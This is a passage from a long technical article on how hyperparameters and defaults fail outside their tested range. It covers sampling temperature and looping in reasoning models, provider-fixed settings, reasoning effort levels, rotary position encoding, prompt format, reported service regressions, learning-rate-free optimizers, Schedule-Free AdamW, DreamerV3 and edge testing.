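After restating, the model faces much the same choice, so at temperature 0 it never leaves the loop. At temperature 1 it leaves the loop, but it gives the correct step a probability of only 14%, compared with 70% for a perfect learner. If wrong steps only waste time, it needs about seven attempts on average, while a perfect learner needs 1.4. This fits the measurements, in which small models at high temperatures seldom looped but still wrote much longer responses than the teacher.

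A second cause is that a model tends to make the same mistake each time it faces a similar choice. On a problem about counting eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, OpenThinker3-1.5B made an error, reached a contradiction, started again and repeated the error several times. Each repeat also raises the probability of the next, according to *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025), so greedy decoding keeps repeating the text until the response reaches its length limit.

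There is strong evidence that low temperature causes loops in these models, because only the temperature changed between runs. The explanations are less certain, because Pipis and colleagues demonstrated them mainly in small networks trained to find paths through artificial graphs. In one real case, though, they gave the teacher model, QwQ-32B, the text its student had written just before getting stuck, and QwQ-32B made progress from there even with greedy decoding. This suggests that the student got stuck because of something it had failed to learn, which a higher temperature can only partly make up for.

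### From recommended values to fixed ones

Model developers now warn against low temperatures. For its R1 reasoning model, DeepSeek recommended 0.6, or anything from 0.5 to 0.7, "to prevent endless repetitions or incoherent outputs". Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0 and says that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly in complex mathematics and reasoning. A default of 0.2, like GitLab's, would be well below both recommendations.

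By late 2026, several developers had gone further and removed the control:

| Model | Recommendation or rule |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 and 3.1 | Keep temperature at 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 and 3.7 Flash | Service ignores temperature and top-p |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, run locally | Temperature 1.0, with top-p 0.95 for agents and 1.0 otherwise |
| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning | Temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95, no presence penalty |
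| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reasoning | Temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95, presence penalty 1.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Users can't change temperature, top-p or penalties |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Service no longer supports temperature or top-p |

The two Qwen models belong to the same generation, but Qwen recommends no presence penalty for one and 1.5 for the other. Someone who switches between them and keeps the old settings could get much more repetition or much less. Qwen also recommends lowering the second model's temperature to 0.6 for precise coding tasks. A user of that model reported that Qwen had listed two sets of values for the same mode on one page, with presence penalties of 1.5 and 2.0. The page later gave identical values in both places.

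A host that runs another developer's model adds its own defaults. DeepSeek recommends a temperature of 1.0 for people who run V4-Pro-0813 themselves, but EmpirioLabs' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* lists defaults of 0.7 for temperature and 0.9 for top-p. A user who keeps the defaults may therefore get different behaviour from the same model on different hosts.

Google stopped supporting the sampling settings on July 21, 2026, according to TechDevNotes (2026). Google says that Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores temperature, top-p and top-k, and that later generations will return an error. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* still describes them as ignored, while its *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page says that penalties already cause an error. Moonshot fixes the values on Kimi K2.6. For Claude Opus 4.7, OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* says that its service ignores the settings, while *Anyone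 else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, a developer's post, reports an error for any non-default value. Both could be right if OpenRouter removes the settings before passing requests on to the provider.

When a service does not apply a setting, returning an error is more useful than silently ignoring it. DeepSeek's *思考模式*, the company's guide to its reasoning mode, explains that the service accepts a temperature for compatibility with older software but ignores it. A developer could try temperatures from 0 to 1, find no difference in quality, and conclude that the model is insensitive to temperature, even though every run used the same value. DeepSeek's smaller model accepts top-p in this mode but treats anything below 0.95 as 0.95, so a search from 0.5 to 0.95 would also show no difference.

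Removing the control protects users from choosing a bad setting, but some users had good reasons for their choices. Greedy decoding, for example, gave developers fairly repeatable output for testing software. Google suggests writing explicit rules in the system prompt instead, which can narrow the range of answers but doesn't remove the randomness from sampling. Fixed settings may not stop looping either. In *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, a user reports that when more than 100 requests ran at once, 3% to 5% of them fell into endless reasoning and used up limits of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. This single account doesn't establish whether load, temperature or something else was the cause.

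### The same word for different amounts of reasoning

As providers remove the temperature setting, reasoning effort is becoming the main setting that users can change. More effort lets the model reason for longer, which usually improves answers to hard questions but takes more time and costs more money. Providers offer levels with names such as low, medium and high, which have no fixed meaning.

According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, a request that doesn't specify an effort level runs at medium, whereas the same request to Opus 5 ran at high. Opus 5.5 also tends to reason for longer than Opus 5 at any given level. A developer who changes only the model name in such a request therefore can't tell from the level names whether the model will reason more or less. Anthropic's *Migration guide* advises testing the levels again on one's own tasks when moving to a new model, just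 as a learning rate should be tested again when the network changes.

DeepSeek's service accepts seven names for effort but has only three levels. Requests for "medium" and "xhigh" both run at high. According to DeepSeek's older *Thinking Mode*, until an update planned for August 2026, V4-Pro also ran "low" requests at high and "xhigh" requests at the maximum. Comparisons of low and high effort on that model before the update therefore used the same setting for both.

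Published scores may also use a level that most users don't. DeepSeek's default is high, but the company evaluated V4-Pro-0813 on coding-agent benchmarks at the maximum, so customers who keep the default shouldn't expect the same scores. DeepSeek disclosed this setting, but much of the tuning behind published results is undisclosed. Google's defaults vary within one product line, from medium for Gemini 3.6 Flash to minimal for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The minimal level suits simple work such as extracting data from documents. Google recommends medium or high for agents that use tools over many steps, because the model may otherwise stop using its tools too early.

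### Inputs longer than the training text

Input length can also leave its tested range, and here the relevant constant is inside the model. A transformer, the usual kind of language model, compares each token with earlier ones to determine which of them matter, and this requires information about how far apart they are. Most recent models use rotary position encoding, which Su and colleagues introduced in 2021. It splits each token's vector, a list of numbers, into pairs, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. Rotating two vectors by the same angle leaves their comparison unchanged, so position affects the result only through the distance between the tokens.

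Each pair rotates at its own speed. In a vector with d dimensions, pair i turns by

base^(−2i/d) radians per token,

where i runs from 0 to d/2 − 1 and the base is 10,000 in the original design. With 128 dimensions there are 64 pairs. The fastest makes a full turn every 6.3 tokens. The slowest turns by about 0.000115 radians per token, so a full turn takes about 54,000 tokens.

If a developer trains this model on texts of 4,096 tokens, 18 of the 64 pairs never complete a turn, and the slowest covers only 27 degrees, or 7.5% of a turn. An input of 32,768 tokens takes the slowest pair to 217 degrees, but the model was not trained on that pair's angles between 27 and 217 degrees. Tests on inputs of up to 4,096 tokens would not reveal any problem, just as tasks with low curvature did not reveal the limit on the learning rate.

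One remedy is to divide every position by eight, a method Chen and colleagues called position interpolation in 2023. Token 32,768 then gets the angles that token 4,096 had in training, so every pair stays within the range it had in training. But the fastest pair then turns by only 7 degrees from one token to the next, down from 57, which makes adjacent words harder to tell apart until the model has had some further training.

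Raising the base slows the pairs unequally. With a base of about 82,700, the slowest pair turns at an eighth of its old speed and the fastest doesn't change, which preserves the information about which words are adjacent. But a pair in between that covered 87% of a turn in training slows by a factor of only 4.6. Over an input eight times as long, it makes about one and a half turns and so passes through some angles it never reached in training. A method called YaRN addresses this by slowing each pair according to how many turns it made in training. It leaves the fast pairs alone, slows the slowest by the full factor and slows the rest by something in between. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro* lists YaRN among the features of that model, which accepts a million tokens. SGLang describes Qwen3.6 as handling 262,144 tokens natively and more than a million with extension, so somebody has to turn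 the extension on for that model to accept a million.

These methods keep the angles in a familiar range, but they don't guarantee that the model will use a long input well. Modarressi and colleagues tested this in 2025 with a benchmark called NoLiMa, which hides one relevant fact in a long text and asks about it in different words, so that the model can't find it by matching words. GPT-4o answered 99.3% of questions correctly with short texts and 69.7% with 32,000 tokens, a quarter of the length it accepted. Newer models may do better, and the result reflects the difficulty of ignoring irrelevant text as well as any weakness in position encoding. It is still a good reason to treat an advertised context length as the longest input a service will accept, and to test quality separately at the lengths that matter.

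### Prompt format

A model receives each question in a format, which includes the system prompt, the layout of any worked examples, and the markers that separate speakers. People who run benchmarks have to choose a format, but they often don't think of it as a setting. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues measured its effect by changing details such as spacing, punctuation and capital letters without changing the content of the questions. On one task, the accuracy of the open model LLaMA-2-13B differed by 76 percentage points between two reasonable formats. That was the largest gap they found, so typical effects are much smaller, and newer models have been trained far more on following instructions. But testing a model in only one format can't show how large the effect is for that model and task.

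Advice about format also goes out of date. DeepSeek told users of the original R1 to avoid a system prompt and put all instructions in the user's message. A few months later, it announced that an updated R1 supported system prompts, and published the one its own app used. A program written for the first version would still work with the second, but it would follow a restriction that no longer applied. For V4-Pro-0813, DeepSeek supplies scripts that turn a conversation into the exact text the model expects, so a host is less likely to get the format slightly wrong.

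### Changes that passed the provider's tests

Providers can change these settings after release, and customers may notice only that the answers seem worse. Anthropic described three such faults in a September 2025 report. One was a compiler bug that affected the fast approximation the servers used to select the highest-scoring tokens before the random draw. The bug sometimes made it discard the most probable token, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. Another fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for million-token inputs. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, but 16% in the worst hour, after a routine load-balancing change.

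Users' complaints led Anthropic to discover the faults. Its tests had missed them partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token in the middle of an answer may not change the final score. The company replaced the approximation with an exact calculation, corrected the routing, and began running quality tests on the systems that serve customers.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three more cases, from March and April 2026, in its programming tool Claude Code. In the first, on March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly worse results on most tasks but much shorter waits, which seemed a good tradeoff. Users soon complained that the tool felt less intelligent.

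The tests had therefore detected a loss but hadn't shown how much it would matter to users. If medium effort made no difference on 90% of tasks but lowered scores by 20 percentage points on the hardest 10%, the average would fall by only two points, but people who used the tool for hard problems would notice. Anthropic first tried to make the setting more visible with a startup notice and a selector, but most users stayed on medium. This is unusually direct evidence of how much a default matters, since they had an easy alternative and a reason to use it. On April 7 the company restored high effort as the default, and it later gave Opus 4.7 an even higher one.

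The second case began on March 26 with a change meant to save money and time. When a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once. A bug made it delete reasoning again at every later turn, so the model kept working without a record of why it had taken its earlier actions. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The repeated deletions also stopped the service from reusing stored text, which probably explains separate complaints that users were reaching their usage limits too fast.

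That change had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The fault appeared only in sessions that were resumed after being left for an hour, so tests on fresh sessions could not catch it. Two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce, and finding the cause took more than a week. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. When it later had two of its models review the faulty code, along with the other code needed for context, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. The company is now giving its automated reviewer access to more of the surrounding code.

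When a developer moves a conversation to Opus 5.5 from a model whose reasoning Opus 5.5 can't read, the service drops that reasoning by design and the request succeeds. An optional setting reports the loss, but developers have to know to turn it on.

The third case was a change to the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. After several weeks of testing showed no decline, Anthropic released the change on April 16. During the investigation, it ran a broader set of tests, removing one line of the prompt at a time. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

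A drop of that size is easy to miss. Suppose a model solves 70% of 500 test problems, and the 3% drop is in percentage points. The difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about 2.9 points, so a real three-point drop is hard to distinguish from chance. Reducing the standard error to 1.5 points takes about 1,900 problems, although comparing the two prompts problem by problem can lower that number. Choosing the right test is harder, since the earlier set had shown no drop after weeks of use.

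The three changes affected different groups of users at different times, so their combined effect looked like a general decline, and Anthropic at first couldn't distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It has since said that more of its staff will use the public version of Claude Code. It also said it will run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt, and limit instructions written for one model to that model. Changes that might make the model less capable will have a longer trial period and then a gradual release.

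## Methods that widen the range in which a setting works

Longer trials and gradual releases can catch a bad setting before it reaches most users. A developer can also try to make the setting harder to get wrong. muP does this for network width by redefining the learning rate so that its best value changes little as width changes. Other methods calculate a setting from measurements taken during the run, or eliminate the setting. If a default has to stay, the developer can find out in advance where it stops working.

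### A learning rate computed during the run

For one well-understood class of problems, theory gives the best constant learning rate. The loss must be convex, which roughly means that it has the shape of a single bowl, and no gradient may be longer than some bound G. Over N steps, the best rate is then

η = D / (G√N),

where D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. An optimizer can measure gradients as it goes, but nobody knows D in advance, because finding the best weights is the purpose of training.

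Learning-rate-free optimizers set the step size using an estimate of D, the distance from the starting point to the solution. *Learning-Rate-Free Learning by D-Adaptation* (Defazio and Mishchenko, 2023) introduced D-Adaptation, which keeps a lower bound on D that rises during the run. If the run converges, the bound ends at no less than about 37% of D. Prodigy is a refinement of D-Adaptation.

DoG, short for "distance over gradients", is easier to follow. Ivgi, Hinder and Carmon (2023), in *DoG is SGD's Best Friend*, replace D with the farthest distance that the weights have yet moved from their starting point x₀. They replace G√N with the root of the summed squared gradients:

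ηₜ = maxᵢ≤ₜ ‖xᵢ − x₀‖ / √(Σᵢ≤ₜ ‖gᵢ‖²)

The first step has a small fixed length r because there is no earlier movement to measure. While the weights keep moving away from their starting point, the distance grows quickly and the learning rate rises. Once they stop getting farther away, noisy gradients keep adding to the sum and the learning rate falls.

Here is DoG on the quadratic example, with loss λw²/2, a start at w = 1 and r = 0.01:

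| Step | Position w | Farthest distance so far | Learning rate × λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.024 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.079 |
| 15 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.26 |

Gradient descent is stable here as long as the last column stays below 2. The table is the same for every curvature λ, because the gradient is proportional to λ and the learning rate to 1/λ, so λ cancels in each step. After 20 steps, w is 0.12 from the minimum whether λ is 1 or 25. With the fixed default of η = 0.1, w also ended 0.12 away at λ = 1, but it ended 3,325 away at λ = 25.

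DoG still has constants, including r, which sets the first step. Too small a value slows DoG down. With r at a millionth instead of a hundredth, it takes about 80 steps instead of 14 to cover half the distance. Too large a value can be worse, because training may diverge. For image models, Ivgi and colleagues set r to 0.0001 times the sum of one and the length of the starting weight vector. The same rule made some language models diverge, so they lowered the factor to a millionth for language models. On a ResNet-50 with batch normalization, however, smaller values reduced accuracy. So r has a tested range too, though usually a much wider one than a learning rate has.

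DoG's formula also has an implicit constant, c, which multiplies the learning rate and is set to 1. An earlier result on gradient descent with a fixed rate of this form gives a guarantee only for c below 1. Its error bound is 1/(c(1 − c²)) times the best possible one. This factor is 2.7 at c = 0.5 and 5.8 at c = 0.9, and it grows without limit as c approaches 1. Ivgi and colleagues chose c = 1 anyway because they expected the best performance close to the highest stable value. In their tests, values from about 0.5 to 1.5 were useful, and larger ones made training diverge in six of eight cases. DoG therefore runs near its stability limit by design, and it works only if its measurements track that limit as it changes from task to task.

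When Ivgi and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models, DoG performed about as well as well-tuned gradient descent in 79 of 80 combinations of model and task. Tuning the learning rate separately for each combination took five to seven times as much computation as using DoG. Well-tuned Adam tended to beat both DoG and gradient descent. DoG's results also depend on averaging the weights over the run. When the team trained an image classifier from scratch, DoG's final weights scored 85.2% and the averaged weights 96.4%.

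### The price of not knowing the problem

Carmon and Hinder (2024) asked how well any method of this kind could do in *The Price of Adaptivity in Stochastic Convex Optimization*. They define the price of adaptivity as the worst-case ratio of the error of an algorithm that is not given the problem's constants to the error of the best algorithm that is. If the gradient bound G is known and the distance D is uncertain by a factor of ρ, the price grows only as √ln ρ. For a millionfold uncertainty, that is about 3.7, ignoring constant factors.

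The penalty is much higher if both D and G are uncertain. For gradients with a firm upper limit, it grows at least in proportion to the smaller of the two uncertainties, divided by √N. The paper concludes that parameter-free methods can't avoid this penalty.

This is because a run may never include a rare but important example. Suppose an algorithm starts at x = 0 and draws 10,000 examples. In problem A, every example has the loss |x − 1,000|, so the best x is 1,000. In problem B, one example in 10,000, on average, instead has the loss 20,000·|x|, which adds 2|x| to the average loss and moves the best x to 0. About 37% of runs on B never draw the rare example, so they get the same data as a run on A. Whatever x the algorithm then returns, its loss is about 500 or more above the minimum on at least one of the two problems.

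Knowing either constant would help, since a gradient bound of 1 rules out B and a distance bound of 1 rules out A. Running longer also helps if gradients have a firm limit. Over a million steps, even a thousandfold uncertainty in both constants need not worsen the result much. If only the average squared gradient is bounded, running longer does not remove the penalty. These worst cases show that no cleverer formula can make an optimizer safe on every problem, but they were built to be hard and don't show that ordinary training suffers this much.

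A method can avoid the result by using more information about the problem. *Clipping the Price of Adaptivity at the Tail* (Kreisler, Carmon and Hinder, 2026) considers losses that depend on a model's output, and limits how far that output may differ from a fixed reference model's. A rare input then can't produce an enormous error, and the price of adaptivity becomes logarithmic even when both constants are unknown. The version designed to save computation still trains with a grid of settings and selects among the results, so tuning is more reliable but still necessary.

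### Learning-rate-free methods on shared tasks

The largest direct comparison is less encouraging than DoG's own tests. Kasimbeg, Roulet and colleagues (2025), in *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?*, ran these optimizers on eight AlgoPerf workloads with the published constants, no added decay schedule and no weight decay. One optimizer reached the target on one workload, and the others reached no targets. On ResNet-50, all of them had error rates above 30%, compared with 22.6% for NAdamW.

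That comparison was uneven because the team had searched for NAdamW settings that suited all eight workloads. It then ran a similar search for the new methods. Only Prodigy and Mechanic did well enough to justify the full search, which tried 200 settings at each of three training lengths. Prodigy's best benchmark score was 0.477 and Mechanic's was 0.469, compared with 0.498 for AdamW and 0.480 for NAdamW.

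These gaps are too small to rank the four, since AdamW's best score fell from 0.498 to 0.242 when its learning rate reached zero after half of the allowed steps instead of a third. Removing the learning rate should have made the search easier, because the same number of trials had one fewer setting to cover, but no advantage appeared. Prodigy and Mechanic still needed values for β₁, β₂, weight decay, warmup and the step at which the schedule's decay ends. Kasimbeg, Roulet and colleagues also chose and scored the settings on the same workloads, so their improved defaults may do worse elsewhere.

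### Averaging the weights instead of setting an end date

A decay schedule requires the developer to decide in advance when training will end. With a half cosine over 10,000 steps, the learning rate at step 5,000 is still half its peak, so the weights of a model stopped there have not settled. At step 10,000 the rate is zero, so training cannot continue without a change to the schedule.

Decay helps because smaller steps reduce the random movement of the weights around a good solution. Averaging the weights from different steps can do the same. If their deviations were independent, the average of 100 of them would typically be a tenth as large as a single deviation. Real deviations are correlated, so averaging reduces them more slowly.

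Schedule-Free AdamW, which Defazio and colleagues introduced in 2024, builds this averaging into the optimizer. It uses three sets of weights. The base weights z take the steps, and x is a running average of z. The optimizer computes gradients at a mixture of the two,

y = a·x + (1 − a)·z,

where a is a constant between 0 and 1. The average x is the model to evaluate or use, and it is available at any step. The learning rate, warmup, betas and weight decay all remain as settings.

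The version that won AlgoPerf's single-setting leaderboard in 2026 scored 0.568 and reached six of the nine targets, missing those for language modelling and both ImageNet classifiers. The runner-up, essentially AdamW, scored 0.519 and also reached six. Much of the winner's lead came from speed. In translation, for example, it needed 43% of the time allowed, compared with 72% for the runner-up. Entries could use an estimate of each workload's length, so the contest didn't test the method's main convenience, which is that it doesn't need to know the length in advance.

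The software framework also mattered. A version of Schedule-Free AdamW written in a different framework came fifth and reached five targets, including language modelling and one of the ImageNet classifiers that the winner had missed. Kasimbeg and colleagues attribute the difference to how fast the frameworks run. A default that works within a time limit in one framework may therefore fail in another, even if the mathematics is the same.

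An earlier version had a fault that tuning its listed settings would not have fixed. Batch normalization subtracts the mean of a layer's activity and divides by its standard deviation. During training it measures both on the current batch and keeps running estimates for evaluation. The earlier version collected these estimates at y, where it computed gradients, but evaluated the model at x.

Suppose a layer's activity has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 at y, but a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 at x. Normalizing the activity at x with the estimates from y gives a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, instead of 0 and 1. Later layers then receive inputs unlike those they were trained on. Validation accuracy stalled on ResNet-50.

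The new version stops updating the estimates at y and instead collects them at x, by running the network there once more every third step. ResNet-50 then trained stably, although it still missed the target. The developers changed the averaging and weight decay at the same time, so comparing the versions doesn't isolate the effect of the fix. The mismatch still explains the failure well, because batch normalization relies on training and evaluation using the same weights. Most optimizers meet this condition, so few people would think to state it.

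### One configuration for more than 150 tasks

The best evidence that fixed settings can work across many domains comes from DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning algorithm. It learns a model of its environment, then trains an actor and a critic on sequences the model predicts. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, tested it on more than 150 tasks in eight domains, including Atari games, simulated robots, three-dimensional mazes and Minecraft. With one configuration, it matched or beat the specialized algorithms they compared it with, many of them tuned for a single domain.

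Much of the design keeps numbers in a familiar range. Atari high scores run from 10 to 89 million, so no one learning rate suits a network that has to predict them directly. DreamerV3 compresses large values with

symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1),

which turns 10 into 2.4 and 89 million into 18.3. For rewards and returns, the network predicts probabilities over fixed bins instead of a single number. A target halfway between two bins gives each of them a weight of one half. The size of the gradient then depends on the probabilities and not on the size of the reward. The bins run from about −485 million to 485 million, so this technique has a limit too, but one well beyond any Atari score.

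Percentile scaling, which Adkins and colleagues tested in PPO, lets the same exploration bonus work in every domain. DreamerV3 also clips any gradient whose norm exceeds 30% of the norm of the weights it would change, so the limit grows with the weights. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), an earlier report on the algorithm, lists an ε of 10⁻²⁰ for its optimizer, far below Adam's default.

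Minecraft is the most convincing test of the default configuration because tuning there would have taken too long. Hafner and colleagues ran the defaults with block breaking sped up, and all ten agents learned to find diamonds, a task that requires a long chain of tools and gives few rewards. The team had presumably used some of the other benchmarks while developing the algorithm, so those results are weaker evidence about new tasks.

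Good defaults can still leave room for tuning. The team set the replay ratio, which controls how much training the agent does per step of experience, to suit each benchmark's length, and the number of environment copies running at once ranged from 1 to 64 across benchmarks. *DreamerV3 for Traffic Signal Control* (2025) reports that users need to adjust the replay ratio and the model size. In *Flying on Imagination* (2026), which used models of this kind for small drones, changing the network's size changed the evaluation loss by about 20%, while changing the random seed changed it by less than 5%.

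When Hafner and colleagues removed the techniques one at a time on 14 tasks, each was critical on some tasks and made little difference on others. A developer who tested on only a few tasks could easily have discarded one as useless.

It is less clear that the techniques help other algorithms. Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, added several of them to PPO. Atari researchers usually clip rewards, limiting each to 1. Without clipping, the techniques improved PPO greatly and recovered most of the benefit of clipping. With clipping, they made little difference, and on simulated robot tasks, where rewards already had a standard scale, they slightly reduced performance. The PPO normalization study by Adkins and colleagues also found that such techniques can have drawbacks.

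The fixed bins did worst. With symlog switched off, Sullivan and colleagues had to choose the range of the bins themselves, and that choice significantly affected performance, so the technique had replaced one setting with another. The parts of DreamerV3 that mattered most in Hafner and colleagues' own tests balance the losses of its environment model. Sullivan and colleagues couldn't transfer these parts to PPO because it has no such model. DreamerV3's settings probably carry over well as a set, within DreamerV3.

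### Finding the edges before use

A developer who keeps an ordinary default can still measure the range in which it works. The developer first lists what may change in use, such as the units of the data, the batch size, the model size or the length of training. The developer then decides what counts as failure and varies each quantity until the system fails.

In the quadratic example, suppose the default is η = 0.1 and a run passes if 100 steps reduce its distance from the minimum to 1% of the starting distance or less. Doubling λ from 1 gives passes at 2, 4, 8 and 16 and a failure at 32. Repeatedly testing the midpoint between the last pass and the first failure puts the upper edge of the range between 19.5 and 20. Halving λ from 1 and then testing midpoints in the same way puts the lower edge between 0.44 and 0.5. Below that edge, training is stable but too slow to pass. The whole search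 takes 15 runs.

Quantities that are likely to change together need testing together, since adding Nesterov momentum, for example, lowers the largest safe curvature. The record kept with the default could look like this:

| Quantity varied | Other conditions | Range that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature λ | No momentum | 0.5 to 19.5, with failures found on both sides |
| Nesterov momentum | λ = 1 | 0 to 0.9, with nothing higher tried |
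| Curvature λ | Nesterov momentum of 0.9 | 0.5 to about 13, with nothing lower tried |

It matters whether a range ends at a failure or only where testing stopped. A later user might reasonably try momentum of 0.95 at λ = 1, but not λ = 25.

The last step is to check, during use, that the system is still within the recorded range. For the gem model, a program can calculate λ from the weights of the stones before each retraining, and stop with a warning if the weights are in carats or the stones are much heavier. For a neural network, λ changes during training and takes a lot of computation to measure, so the developer has to use easier checks, such as comparing Adam's ε with the typical gradient. If a check fails, the developer may need to choose a new setting or, if a classifier's scores no longer match the true risks, recalibrate it.

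Random variation between runs makes it harder to find the edges of the range where a setting works. If a setting fails in one run out of 12, a single run will succeed 92% of the time, and it takes 35 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Patterson and colleagues recommend comparing algorithms in two stages, a search followed by further runs. The same plan suits this problem, with a few runs to locate each edge roughly and many more close to it.

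The number of runs grows quickly with the number of quantities. Testing ten quantities separately at 15 runs each takes 150 runs, but testing all 45 pairs on five-by-five grids would take 1,125. For a large language model, even 15 full runs are impractical, and the edges of a working range found on a small model may move as the model grows. Testing only the most influential hyperparameters would take fewer runs, but Omi and colleagues found that these often differ between environments, so a developer can't safely choose them from a single task.

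Rare cases limit both testing and learning-rate-free optimizers. If one input in 10,000 makes a system fail, a random test set of 10,000 inputs has a 37% chance of containing no such input. A developer who suspects that a particular kind of rare input causes failures can add examples of it to the test set.

The procedure also misses changes that aren't on the list. One example is the mismatch between training and evaluation weights in Schedule-Free AdamW. Another is a doubling of the price per gram in the gem model. The doubling doesn't affect λ, so every check passes, but the model undervalues every stone unless someone retrains it. Comparing predictions with actual sale prices would reveal the error whatever its cause, but only after the dealer had sold some stones too cheaply.
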